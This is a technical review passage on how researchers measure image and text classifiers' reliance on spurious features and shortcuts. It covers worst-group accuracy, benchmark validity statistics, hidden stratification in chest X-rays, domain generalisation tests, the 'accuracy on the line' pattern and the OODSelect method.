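### Low scores without a shortcut

Researchers often treat worst-group accuracy as a measure of reliance on spurious features. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) states that this accuracy will be high if a model does not exploit such features. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) calls a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy "a strong indicator" of reliance. But a model can also do badly on a group because it has seen few examples from that group or because the examples are difficult.

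Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguish four ways in which the proportions of groups can differ between training and testing. They start from Bayes' rule, which in this report's notation gives

P(Y|X) = [P(C|Y) / P(C)] × [P(S|Y,C) / P(S|C)] × P(Y).

The first factor is the evidence from the core feature, which is assumed not to change. The second is the additional evidence from the spurious feature, and the third is how common the class is. Either of the last two can mislead a model if the training proportions were unusual.

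| Type | Training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The feature is associated with a class | Cows mostly on grass, camels mostly on sand |
| Attribute imbalance | One value of the feature is rare in every class | Few cows or camels on sand |
| Class imbalance | One class is rare | Few camels |
| Attribute generalisation | One value of the feature is missing | No animals on snow |

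Any of these can lower worst-group accuracy, but only a spurious correlation lets a model predict the label from the background. Waterbirds combines the first three. Bird type is correlated with background, 77% of the training images show landbirds, and 74% have land backgrounds.

The type of shift also affects which remedies work. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets. When they withheld the labels for the spurious feature, existing methods did better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on spurious correlations and class imbalance. The methods barely helped with attribute imbalance, and sometimes did worse than ERM on attribute generalisation.

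For the two best-known datasets, class imbalance seems to explain much of the low score on CelebA but little of the one on Waterbirds. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, resampling the training data by class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA, but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds. Lynch and colleagues, however, cite earlier work as showing that balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty of both datasets.

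Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures. These lower rates could arise without a shortcut, since subtle fractures are hard to see and cervical fractures are less common, which gave the network fewer to learn from.

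Comparing groups within the same class helps to separate reliance on the background from the difficulty of recognizing the bird. Suppose a model again relies on the background for a share r of the images and uses the bird for the rest, getting a share c of those right. Its accuracy is (1 − r)c + r on matching backgrounds and (1 − r)c on the others, a difference of r. A worst-group accuracy of 60% could come from r = 0.4 and c = 1, in which case accuracy on matching backgrounds would be 100%, or from r = 0 and c = 0.6, in which case it would also be 60%.

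This comparison works fairly well for Waterbirds because its designers chose the backgrounds, so the waterbirds on land should look much like the waterbirds on water. In CelebA, blond men and blond women may differ in other ways, such as hair length, that make hair colour easier or harder to judge. Even in Waterbirds, c may not be equal across backgrounds, because the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, which gives a network few examples for learning to recognise one against trees.

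An experiment with smaller training sets shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of the data would contain only about six waterbirds on land, although about 95% of the images would still have matching backgrounds. The networks may have had too few examples of the rare combinations to learn from, or they may have relied more on the background because so few images contradicted it. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that choosing subsets with a weaker association between bird and background did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy.

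A high worst-group score can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues point out that it is a form of recall, the share of a group's images that the model labels correctly. It doesn't measure precision, the share of the model's "waterbird" answers that are correct. A model can increase its recall on waterbirds by answering "waterbird" more often, while mislabeling more landbirds. Yang and colleagues found that on several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their worst class. Unlike group accuracy, precision also depends on the class proportions in the test set.

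### Whether different benchmarks agree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that methods that do well on one dataset used to measure reliance on spurious features often do not do well on others. If the datasets all measured this reliance, their results should agree. In the accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published, results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Results on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, animals and plants in six contexts such as grass, water and dim light. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++.

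That reversal depends on the experimental setting. When Yang and colleagues withheld all labels for the spurious feature, DFR scored highest on both datasets, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. The NICO++ scores may also be noisy. In the same experiments, one method scored 25.0% and two scored 33.3% with no variation between runs, which suggests that the worst group has very few test images. Bell and colleagues argue that saturation cannot explain the disagreement, because scores vary about as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, but a tiny test group could produce the variation on NICO++ by chance.

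They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: a model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

They measure the first by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, and the second by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. The third requires a way to decide which benchmarks are similar. The strength of the association is not enough for this, because even a perfect association is harmless if the model cannot detect the feature. It also matters how easily the model can learn the feature and how easily it can learn the real task.

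Bell and colleagues therefore define a statistic, K, that compares two versions of the same network. They train one with ERM and the other with a weight on each training image equal to the total number of images divided by the number in its group. In Waterbirds, this gives a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. The statistic is

K = log [P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_RW) / P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_ERM)],

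where X_WG and Y_WG are the test images and labels of the worst group, M_RW is the reweighted network and M_ERM is the ordinary one. K is high when reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable. If the logarithm is natural, a K of 1.32 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.7.

They measure convergent validity by how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others declines as the benchmarks' values of K move apart. A higher score is better.

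| Benchmark | K | Standard deviation across groups | Standard deviation across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Bell and colleagues built two of these datasets to check the method. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it had the same K, as it should. They also found that adding noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds lowered K, while adding it to the birds raised K, because the background helps a model more when the bird is obscured.

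The other new dataset, Animals vs. Plants, has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but the supposed spurious feature is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier could not predict the region better than chance, so a model has little opportunity to use it as a shortcut, and K is low. Yet ERM's accuracy still varied across the groups, with a standard deviation of 6.47 points, about half that for Waterbirds. This is good evidence that accuracy can differ across groups without a shortcut.

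K depends on group labels, which weakens one of the main conclusions. Bell and colleagues reject ImageNetBG, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with backgrounds that correlate with the class, because it meets none of the three requirements. But the version they used has no background labels, so the methods treated each class as a group. K for ImageNetBG therefore compares ERM with a network that balances the classes, and a value near zero doesn't show whether either network relied on backgrounds.

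NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which Bell and colleagues take to mean that spurious correlation is not the main source of difficulty. According to Yang and colleagues, however, at least one of the dataset's groups has no training images, so reweighting cannot give that group more weight. A low K on such a dataset could mean that reweighting is the wrong remedy.

K also depends on the choice of network. Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text, and say that values from the two are not comparable. Within one type of network, K is fairly stable. When they used other learning rates and batch sizes, the new values correlated with the originals at above 0.9, and when they replaced the reweighted network with group DRO, the correlation was 0.97. The cut-offs for the other requirements are less clear. Bell and colleagues accept Animals vs. Plants, with a standard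 deviation of 2.96, as having discriminative power, but reject ImageNetBG, with a standard deviation of 2.16.

They suggest calculating K for a new dataset and choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result on five of the eight datasets they tried. Compared with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, it improved results by at most 2.2 points, and it did 3.6 points worse on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

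Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its labels record gender as a binary judged by an outside annotator. Checking benchmarks against one another has spread beyond research on spurious features. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 AI benchmarks rank the same models, to see whether those that supposedly measure the same concept agree.

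### Groups that nobody labelled

A group test covers only the features that someone has labeled. In medicine, a single diagnosis can include different kinds of cases that the dataset doesn't record separately, a problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification. Their main example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on an X-ray, so a visible drain is a sign that doctors have already treated the condition.

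A radiologist looked through the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. The network's area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure looked good because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains.

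The network was therefore least reliable on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal while a treated one is usually harmless. Its positive predictive value, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, was 0.90 for patients with drains and 0.60 for those without. This second comparison is harder to interpret because positive predictive value also depends on how common pneumothorax is in each group.

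Group accuracies can also depend on the mix of patients when a group contains hidden subgroups. If nobody has labelled the drains, "pneumothorax" is a single group, and its score is an average that changes with the proportions of treated and untreated patients. An emergency department that used the network mostly on new, untreated patients could expect a score closer to 0.77 than to 0.87.

The lower score on untreated patients doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had predicted the difference partly because drains are easy to see, and partly because cases with drains were more common and more accurately labeled. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. It examines a gap in pneumothorax detection between men and women, who had drains at different rates in the data. The gap was statistically significant with the natural distribution of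 drains (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced drains in the training and test data (p > 0.1). They conclude that the shortcut caused a large part of the gap, although a non-significant result doesn't rule out a remaining gap.

Finding such groups by hand takes a specialist's time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method. They clustered the test images of each class by the network's internal features and compared clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. But on a set of bone and joint X-rays, the method barely separated images with metal hardware from the rest, as they made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

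*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a weakness in this approach. Training encourages a network to discard variation that does not help predict the label, so its internal features may not distinguish the groups that matter. This should be less of a problem for shortcuts, since a network that uses drains to predict pneumothorax has to represent them in some form. Clustering may therefore be better at finding groups that differ in a spurious feature than groups that differ in image quality.

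Researchers can sometimes train and select models without exact group labels. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant features such as glasses and smiling. Group DRO trained on the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the version of a model with the highest accuracy on its worst class lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points relative to the best possible choice, while choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0. In both cases, the researchers still needed the true group labels on the test set to measure how well the substitute had worked.

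## Photographs from new places and in new styles: covariate shift

Reversed test sets and group tests both require labels for the spurious feature, but a more common test requires only a record of where each example came from. Researchers divide the data into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or drawing styles, then train a model on some domains and test it on one they held out. Domain generalisation is the problem of performing well on the held-out domain.

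One standard dataset, Terra Incognita, contains pictures from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. A model has to recognise ten kinds of animal, such as bobcats, raccoons and squirrels, at a site that was not in the training data. PACS has seven classes, from dogs to guitars, in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers often hold out the sketches for testing. WILDS contains ten datasets from real applications, including Camelyon, in which a model detects tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data.

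When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM carefully on the seven datasets in DomainBed, it did as well as the best methods designed for such shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation. Shortcuts may do little harm on realistic data, leaving little for a special method to correct, or these tests may be bad at revealing shortcuts.

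### Why a fall in accuracy is ambiguous

A held-out domain usually involves a covariate shift. A sketch of a giraffe still shows a giraffe, but a model trained only on photographs can misclassify it because the training data included no line drawings, even if the model doesn't rely on any spurious feature.

Suppose again that a model relies on the spurious feature S for a share r of the images and uses the core feature C for the rest. Let c be its accuracy when it uses C, and let a be the share of images in which S points to the correct label. If these change to c′ and a′ in the new domain, the model's accuracy falls by

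(1 − r)(c − c′) + r(a − a′).

The part of the fall with c comes from unfamiliar inputs, and the part with a comes from the shortcut. In the reversed set of cows and camels, c was 1 before and after, so the whole fall came from the shortcut. In a new domain, an evaluator sees only the total fall. A fall of 20 points could occur because r is 0 and the animals are harder to recognise, or because r is 0.5 and a has dropped by 0.4.

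The shortcut may also work just as well in the new domain. Raccoons are mostly active at night and squirrels by day, so darkness suggests a raccoon at a new site as it did at the old ones. Suppose a is 0.9 at both, while c falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because the new camera has a worse view. As with the blurred cows and camels, a model then loses less if it relies more on the shortcut. A model that ignores darkness loses 20 points, one with r = 0.5 loses 10, and one that uses only darkness loses none.

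*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) describes an experiment that holds a network's internal representation fixed to isolate errors in the classifier on top of it. Correcting those errors improved accuracy significantly, even with basic methods. The experiment shows where in the network an error arises, but not whether a shortcut caused it, since a classifier can also fail in a new domain without one.

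### Measuring new features and changed associations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, measure two kinds of shift separately. Let z be a value of a feature that does not define the label, with distribution p in training and q in the test data. Let U be the set of values that occur in only one of the two datasets, and V the set of values that occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫<sub>U</sub> |p(z) − q(z)| dz

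correlation shift = ½ ∫<sub>V</sub> √(p(z) q(z)) Σ<sub>y</sub> |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Diversity shift measures how much of the data in each dataset has features that the other lacks, such as snow when every training picture shows grass or sand. Correlation shift measures how much the label probabilities change for features that both datasets share. The square root in its formula gives less weight to features that are rare in either dataset. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues assume that class proportions are the same in both datasets, and note that reweighting the examples can make them equal.

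In the example of cows and camels, if every test animal stands on snow, the diversity shift is ½(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1 and the correlation shift is 0. If the associations are reversed instead, the diversity shift is 0. Grass and sand each make up half of both datasets, and the probability of "cow" changes from 0.9 to 0.1 on grass and from 0.1 to 0.9 on sand, so the correlation shift is ½(0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8. This equals a − a′, and multiplying it by r gives the accuracy lost by relying on the shortcut.

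Real images don't come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which dataset an image and its label came from. To do this well, the network has to find features whose distribution, or whose link with the label, differs between the two datasets. The researchers then estimate how often those features occur in each dataset and apply the formulas. They tested the method on versions of Colored MNIST with a correlation between colour and digit of 0.1 in training and 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 at test. Their estimates of the correlation shift were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. If those settings are shares of images in which colour and label agree, the exact values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the estimates are in the right order but somewhat low.

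Most of the measured datasets lie on or near one of the two axes. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, Terra Incognita, Camelyon and OfficeHome, another collection of images in several styles. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA and NICO, a set of animals and vehicles in different contexts. ImageNet-V2, a later test set for ImageNet, has a noticeable correlation shift even though it looks almost the same as the original.

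Measured correlation shift can be low even when the associations have changed. If someone swapped the backgrounds of the cows and camels and also blurred every picture, no combination of background and sharpness in the test set would have occurred in training. The formulas would count the whole change as diversity shift, although each background is now associated with the wrong animal. Ye and colleagues observed this trade-off when they added blue to the digits and left the reversal of red and green in place. The measurements for Terra Incognita and PACS therefore show that much is new, but not whether the associations behind any shortcuts changed.

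*NICO++* (2023) uses a similar pair of measures, covariate shift and concept shift, to compare nine benchmarks. Its own dataset has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift, which the paper presents as a strength. That makes sense for testing whether models can handle unfamiliar pictures. But if the concept-shift measure picks up changes in the link between context and label, low concept shift is closer to a weakness for testing shortcuts, and it would also fit the negative K that Bell and colleagues found for this dataset.

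### Do different methods win on different shifts?

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on the two groups of datasets. They gave a method one point for each dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and subtracted one point for each where it trailed ERM by more than that. The table shows six of the methods and their accuracy on one dataset from each group.

| Method | Score, diversity shift (4 datasets) | Score, correlation shift (3 datasets) | Terra Incognita | Colored MNIST |
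|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 42.6% | 29.9% |
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 43.6% | 28.6% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 40.7% | 56.3% |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 36.8% | 32.5% |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 42.0% | 60.2% |

RSC suppresses the features that a network depends on most during training. MMD makes the network's features similar across domains, and VREx penalises differences in loss between domains. None of the 15 methods beat ERM on both groups of datasets. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains the DomainBed result, because a method designed for one kind of shift helps little on datasets dominated by the other.

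The scores ignore the size of each difference, so they may make the methods' exchange of places between the two kinds of shift look neater than it is. MMD scores +2 for diversity shift because it gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points of accuracy on each of three datasets, even though it lost more than 4 points on the fourth, Terra Incognita. It scores −1 for correlation shift despite gaining about 21 points on Colored MNIST. The +1 scores of VREx and group DRO come entirely from Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues warn that the score does not show whether one method is definitely better than another.

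On the more realistic datasets with correlation shift, no method helped much. The best one beat ERM by 0.3 points on CelebA and by 2.2 on NICO. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar result for medical data with artificial spurious correlations. Other methods improved on ERM significantly only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it was flipped. Even then, the other methods did much worse than a model trained on the unaltered data.

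The datasets therefore test different things, and a good average score over PACS, Terra Incognita and similar datasets is weak evidence about whether a model relies on shortcuts. There is less evidence that particular methods specialise in particular shifts.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models and found that those with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy across many shifts. The pattern held on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (another standard image collection), on a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose, and on the satellite images and camera-trap pictures in WILDS.

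Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, restate the formal definition. Accuracy is on the line if there are a constant m and a small tolerance ε such that every model satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − m Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)| ≤ ε.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% becomes larger than the step from 50% to 51%. The two accuracies rise together when m is positive and move in opposite directions when it is negative.

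Many researchers have taken the positive pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. They reason that if shortcuts raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, the models with the best ID accuracy should have done worse than other models on the new data, but those models did not.

This inference has two gaps. The first is that the comparison can reveal reliance on the shortcut only if the models differ in how much they rely on it. Suppose every model has r = 0.2 and they differ only in how well they recognise the animal. Better recognition raises accuracy in both domains, so the models lie on a rising line even if each loses 16 points because of the shortcut.

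The shortcut must also become a poor guide in the new domain. Among models that differ only in r, each extra point of ID accuracy changes OOD accuracy by

(a′ − c′) / (a − c)

points. The numerator compares the shortcut with the core feature in the new domain, and the denominator compares them in training. The table applies this formula to four examples.

| Example | a | c | a′ | c′ | OOD change per ID point |
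|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 10% agreement at test | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | −6.5 |
| Coloured digits, 80% agreement at test | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| Raccoons and squirrels at a new site | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +3 |
| Cows and camels, reversed | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +9 |

Only the reversed digits give a falling line. At 80% agreement and at the new camera site, the shortcut still predicts the label better than the core feature does, so models that rely on it more score higher in both domains. In these two cases, a rising line is not evidence against the existence of a shortcut.

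The cows and camels example is different because a model can already classify every photograph correctly by recognising the animal. Relying on the background lowers accuracy slightly in training and greatly on the reversed set, so relying on it less again raises both accuracies.

Later work found exceptions on real data as well. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used a more diverse selection of models. According to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, a fraction of real-world datasets showed patterns other than a strong positive correlation. A correlation that appears universal can therefore depend partly on which models researchers chose to train.

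### Benchmarks that can expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy because most benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would make a shortcut harmful.

The article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) defines a benchmark as misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the OOD data. A well-specified benchmark lets an evaluator tell whether a model uses spurious correlations. For chest X-rays, it would distinguish a model that relies on the lungs from one that relies on a technician's handwriting.

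*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a workshop paper from the year before, states that the shift must either reverse the correlation between the label and the non-causal features or make it much noisier. In the notation above, this amounts to a′ falling below c′. For the coloured digits, a complete reversal isn't necessary, since the colour rule is less accurate than the shape rule whenever colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time.

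The line should then disappear. Suppose using the shortcut raises a model's ID accuracy, making a greater than c. Where a′ is less than c′, the fraction (a′ − c′)/(a − c) is negative, and the models that gained most from the shortcut in training lose most at test. If models also differ in how well they recognise the core feature, the two effects oppose each other, and the models' accuracies may form a scattered cloud instead of a falling line. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo accordingly claim only that such benchmarks have no strong positive correlation.

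Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited leading OOD datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that these datasets are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They also looked at CivilComments, about two million comments from news sites, and concluded that spurious correlations are a concern for text as well as images.

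They list the few datasets they consider well specified and draw some design principles from them. One is to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that could break an association without any action by the evaluator. For example, if a hospital had used a portable scanner mainly for its sickest patients and suddenly had to use it for everyone, the look of a portable scan would no longer indicate severe illness.

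By the same argument, they recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks that are not on the line and avoid averaging over datasets, since the average can hide a harmful shift in one dataset when several others have none. They also recommend caution in choosing models based on data that do not resemble the intended use.

### What the line can and cannot settle

The argument is convincing as a criticism of the usual inference, but it needs more care as a rule for sorting benchmarks, because even a test set that exposes a shortcut can produce a rising line. For example, the reversed set of cows and camels clearly separates a model with r = 0.2 from one with r = 0 and still gives a rising line. Discarding every benchmark with accuracy on the line would mean discarding this one too.

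The rule assumes that a shortcut improves ID accuracy, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues build this into their definition of a spurious correlation. The assumption is often reasonable. Even if the animal's shape determines the label, a network that sometimes gets the shape wrong can be more accurate if it also uses the background. But whether the assumption holds depends on the models as well as the data, so the same test set could be on the line for one collection of models but not for another.

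The lack of a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy doesn't prove that a benchmark is a good test either. If every OOD label were random, ID accuracy wouldn't predict OOD accuracy, but the benchmark would be useless. An evaluator still has to find out whether the association between the spurious feature and the label changed.

Another objection is that a benchmark made of pictures from a new site may predict accuracy at future sites very well. Suppose a wildlife agency wants to install more cameras in the same region, where raccoons will still be nocturnal. In the earlier example, the model that ignores darkness scores 60% at the new site and the model with r = 0.5 scores 75%. If all the later sites resemble that one, the agency is right to prefer the model with the shortcut, and calling the benchmark misspecified would overlook its purpose, which is to predict accuracy at those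 sites.

The benchmark would still give the agency no information about r, because a test can be valid for predicting average accuracy at similar sites without measuring reliance. On raccoons that come out by day, the model that ignores darkness would again score 60%, and the other would score 30%, because darkness now misleads it half the time. Whether that matters depends on how many such raccoons there are and what the agency does with the results.

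The Stanford HAI article quotes Salaudeen as saying that benchmarks on the line "do not contain spurious correlations that models should ignore". The narrower claim in the paper's abstract, that they lack harmful shifts in those correlations, is better because a benchmark can contain many spurious correlations that happen to hold in both domains.

Some researchers go further and hold that a correlation that still holds in aggregate is not spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this view but think it too narrow. Associations that come from social bias, such as the one between occupation and gender, are common in the world, so most datasets will contain them. A model that relies on them can do well on average out of distribution but badly for people who don't fit the pattern.

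### Finding the images where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for such failures. This four-step method searches an OOD test set for a subset on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. It needs no labels for the spurious feature.

1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the same ID data. They trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, with different architectures, starting weights and settings.
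2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID data, and record whether it classifies each OOD image correctly.
3. Choose the number of images n to select, and search for the n images that make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on those images as low as possible.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

Checking every possible subset in the third step would take far too long. They instead give each image a weight between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimise

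correlation + λ(n − sum of the weights)²,

where the second term keeps the total weight close to n. They use 60% of the models to select images, 20% to choose between versions of the selection, and the last 20% for the reported results.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset that still had a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the paper's threshold for more than a weak relationship. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less.

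| Dataset | Pearson, all OOD examples | Subset size | Share of OOD data | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
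| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

(VLCS contains photographs of five kinds of object from four older datasets.)

The chest X-rays give the most striking result. Models trained on four public collections had to decide whether X-rays from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, showed any abnormal finding. Over all 71,433 test images, models with better ID accuracy also had better OOD accuracy, but on a selected 55,000 of them the correlation was negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the subset in one place, and 0.85 and −0.46, with the same signs, in their full table. With 45,000 images the correlation was −0.91, and with 60,000 it was close to zero.

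On Terra Incognita, the correlation was −0.77 with 1,000 images, about 16% of the test site's pictures. The rank correlation was only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18, so a few models with unusual accuracies probably account for much of the −0.77. PACS shows very little of the pattern. Even the result for the 250 sketches in the table barely reaches the threshold, and the rank correlation is positive.

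### Could the selection create the pattern?

The result might be an artifact of the search, because among tens of thousands of images it should be possible to collect some that good models happen to get wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several controls to check for this.

Using separate models for selection and testing is the most important precaution. If the search had only exploited chance errors by particular models, the negative correlation would disappear with new ones. The new models might still be similar to the old ones, so in a further check the models for selection and testing came from different families of architecture, such as ResNets and vision transformers. This changed the strength of the correlation on the chest X-rays but not the conclusion.

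Random subsets of the same size nearly always kept the positive correlation, so a smaller test set alone does not explain the reversal. Selecting the images farthest from the training data did not reproduce the negative correlations either, when distance was measured with features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. This suggests that OODSelect does not merely find the most unusual images.

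They also measured the correlation on the images that the models misclassified most often, to rule out general difficulty as the explanation. It was usually close to zero. This control is weak for the smallest subsets, since every model presumably gets nearly all of those images wrong, and there can be no correlation without differences in accuracy. The control undermines the result for hospital 5 in Camelyon, because the rank correlation was −0.59 on the 1,000 hardest images and +0.35 on the 1,000 images that OODSelect chose. The claim that outliers do not affect the conclusions holds for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but not for every dataset.

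The controls make it unlikely that the X-ray pattern is a fluke, but they do less to establish its cause. When images are labelled by a different rule from the one used in training, a model that has learned the training rule well will be marked wrong on them more often than a poor model will. This is also true of new models and architectures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention that the five X-ray collections differ in their annotation guidelines, so some of the reversal could come from concept shift in the labels rather than from a shortcut.

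The share of images with no finding is almost the same in the X-ray subset as in the full set (39% and 38%), so label shift is not the explanation. The proportions of men and women, of racial groups, and of patients with support devices or certain pleural conditions differ significantly. The proportion with the label for other pleural conditions, for example, rises from 61% to 68%. Support devices are a plausible shortcut, given what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found about chest drains. But a difference in proportions doesn't show that the models used the feature.

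For Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the pictures left out show bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also asked AI models to describe the differences, and got answers such as frost, motion blur and glare. They regard this method as unreliable, and it described VLCS, a set of everyday photographs, as "x-ray or radiographic" in one case. Hidden animals and glare would explain why all models do badly, but they don't by themselves explain why the better models do worse.

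A subset with a falling line can also be large even when the new domain has barely changed the association between the spurious feature and the label, or hasn't changed it at all. For example, colour might agree with the label in 80% of 1,000 coloured test digits, down from 85% in training. The whole set has a rising line because colour still predicts the label better than shape does. If we keep all 200 images in which colour is wrong and slightly fewer than 600 of the others, colour agrees with the label in just under 75% of this subset. Models that rely on colour then do worse on it, so the line falls. This subset contains nearly 80% of the test set. If agreement had stayed at 85%, the same method would still have given a subset with almost 60% of the test set.

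Seen this way, OODSelect is close to a group test without group labels. By choosing which images to keep, it creates the conditional feature shift that the original benchmark lacked. Running the same search on held-out data from the training distribution would help show how much of each benchmark's result is due to the new domain.

A strong negative correlation can also accompany a small loss in accuracy. Suppose that for every 10 points of ID accuracy gained, models lose 2 points of accuracy on 77% of the test images and gain 50 on the rest. Their accuracy on the whole test set rises by about 10 points. The correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the 77% could still be close to −1, because correlation doesn't measure the size of the loss.

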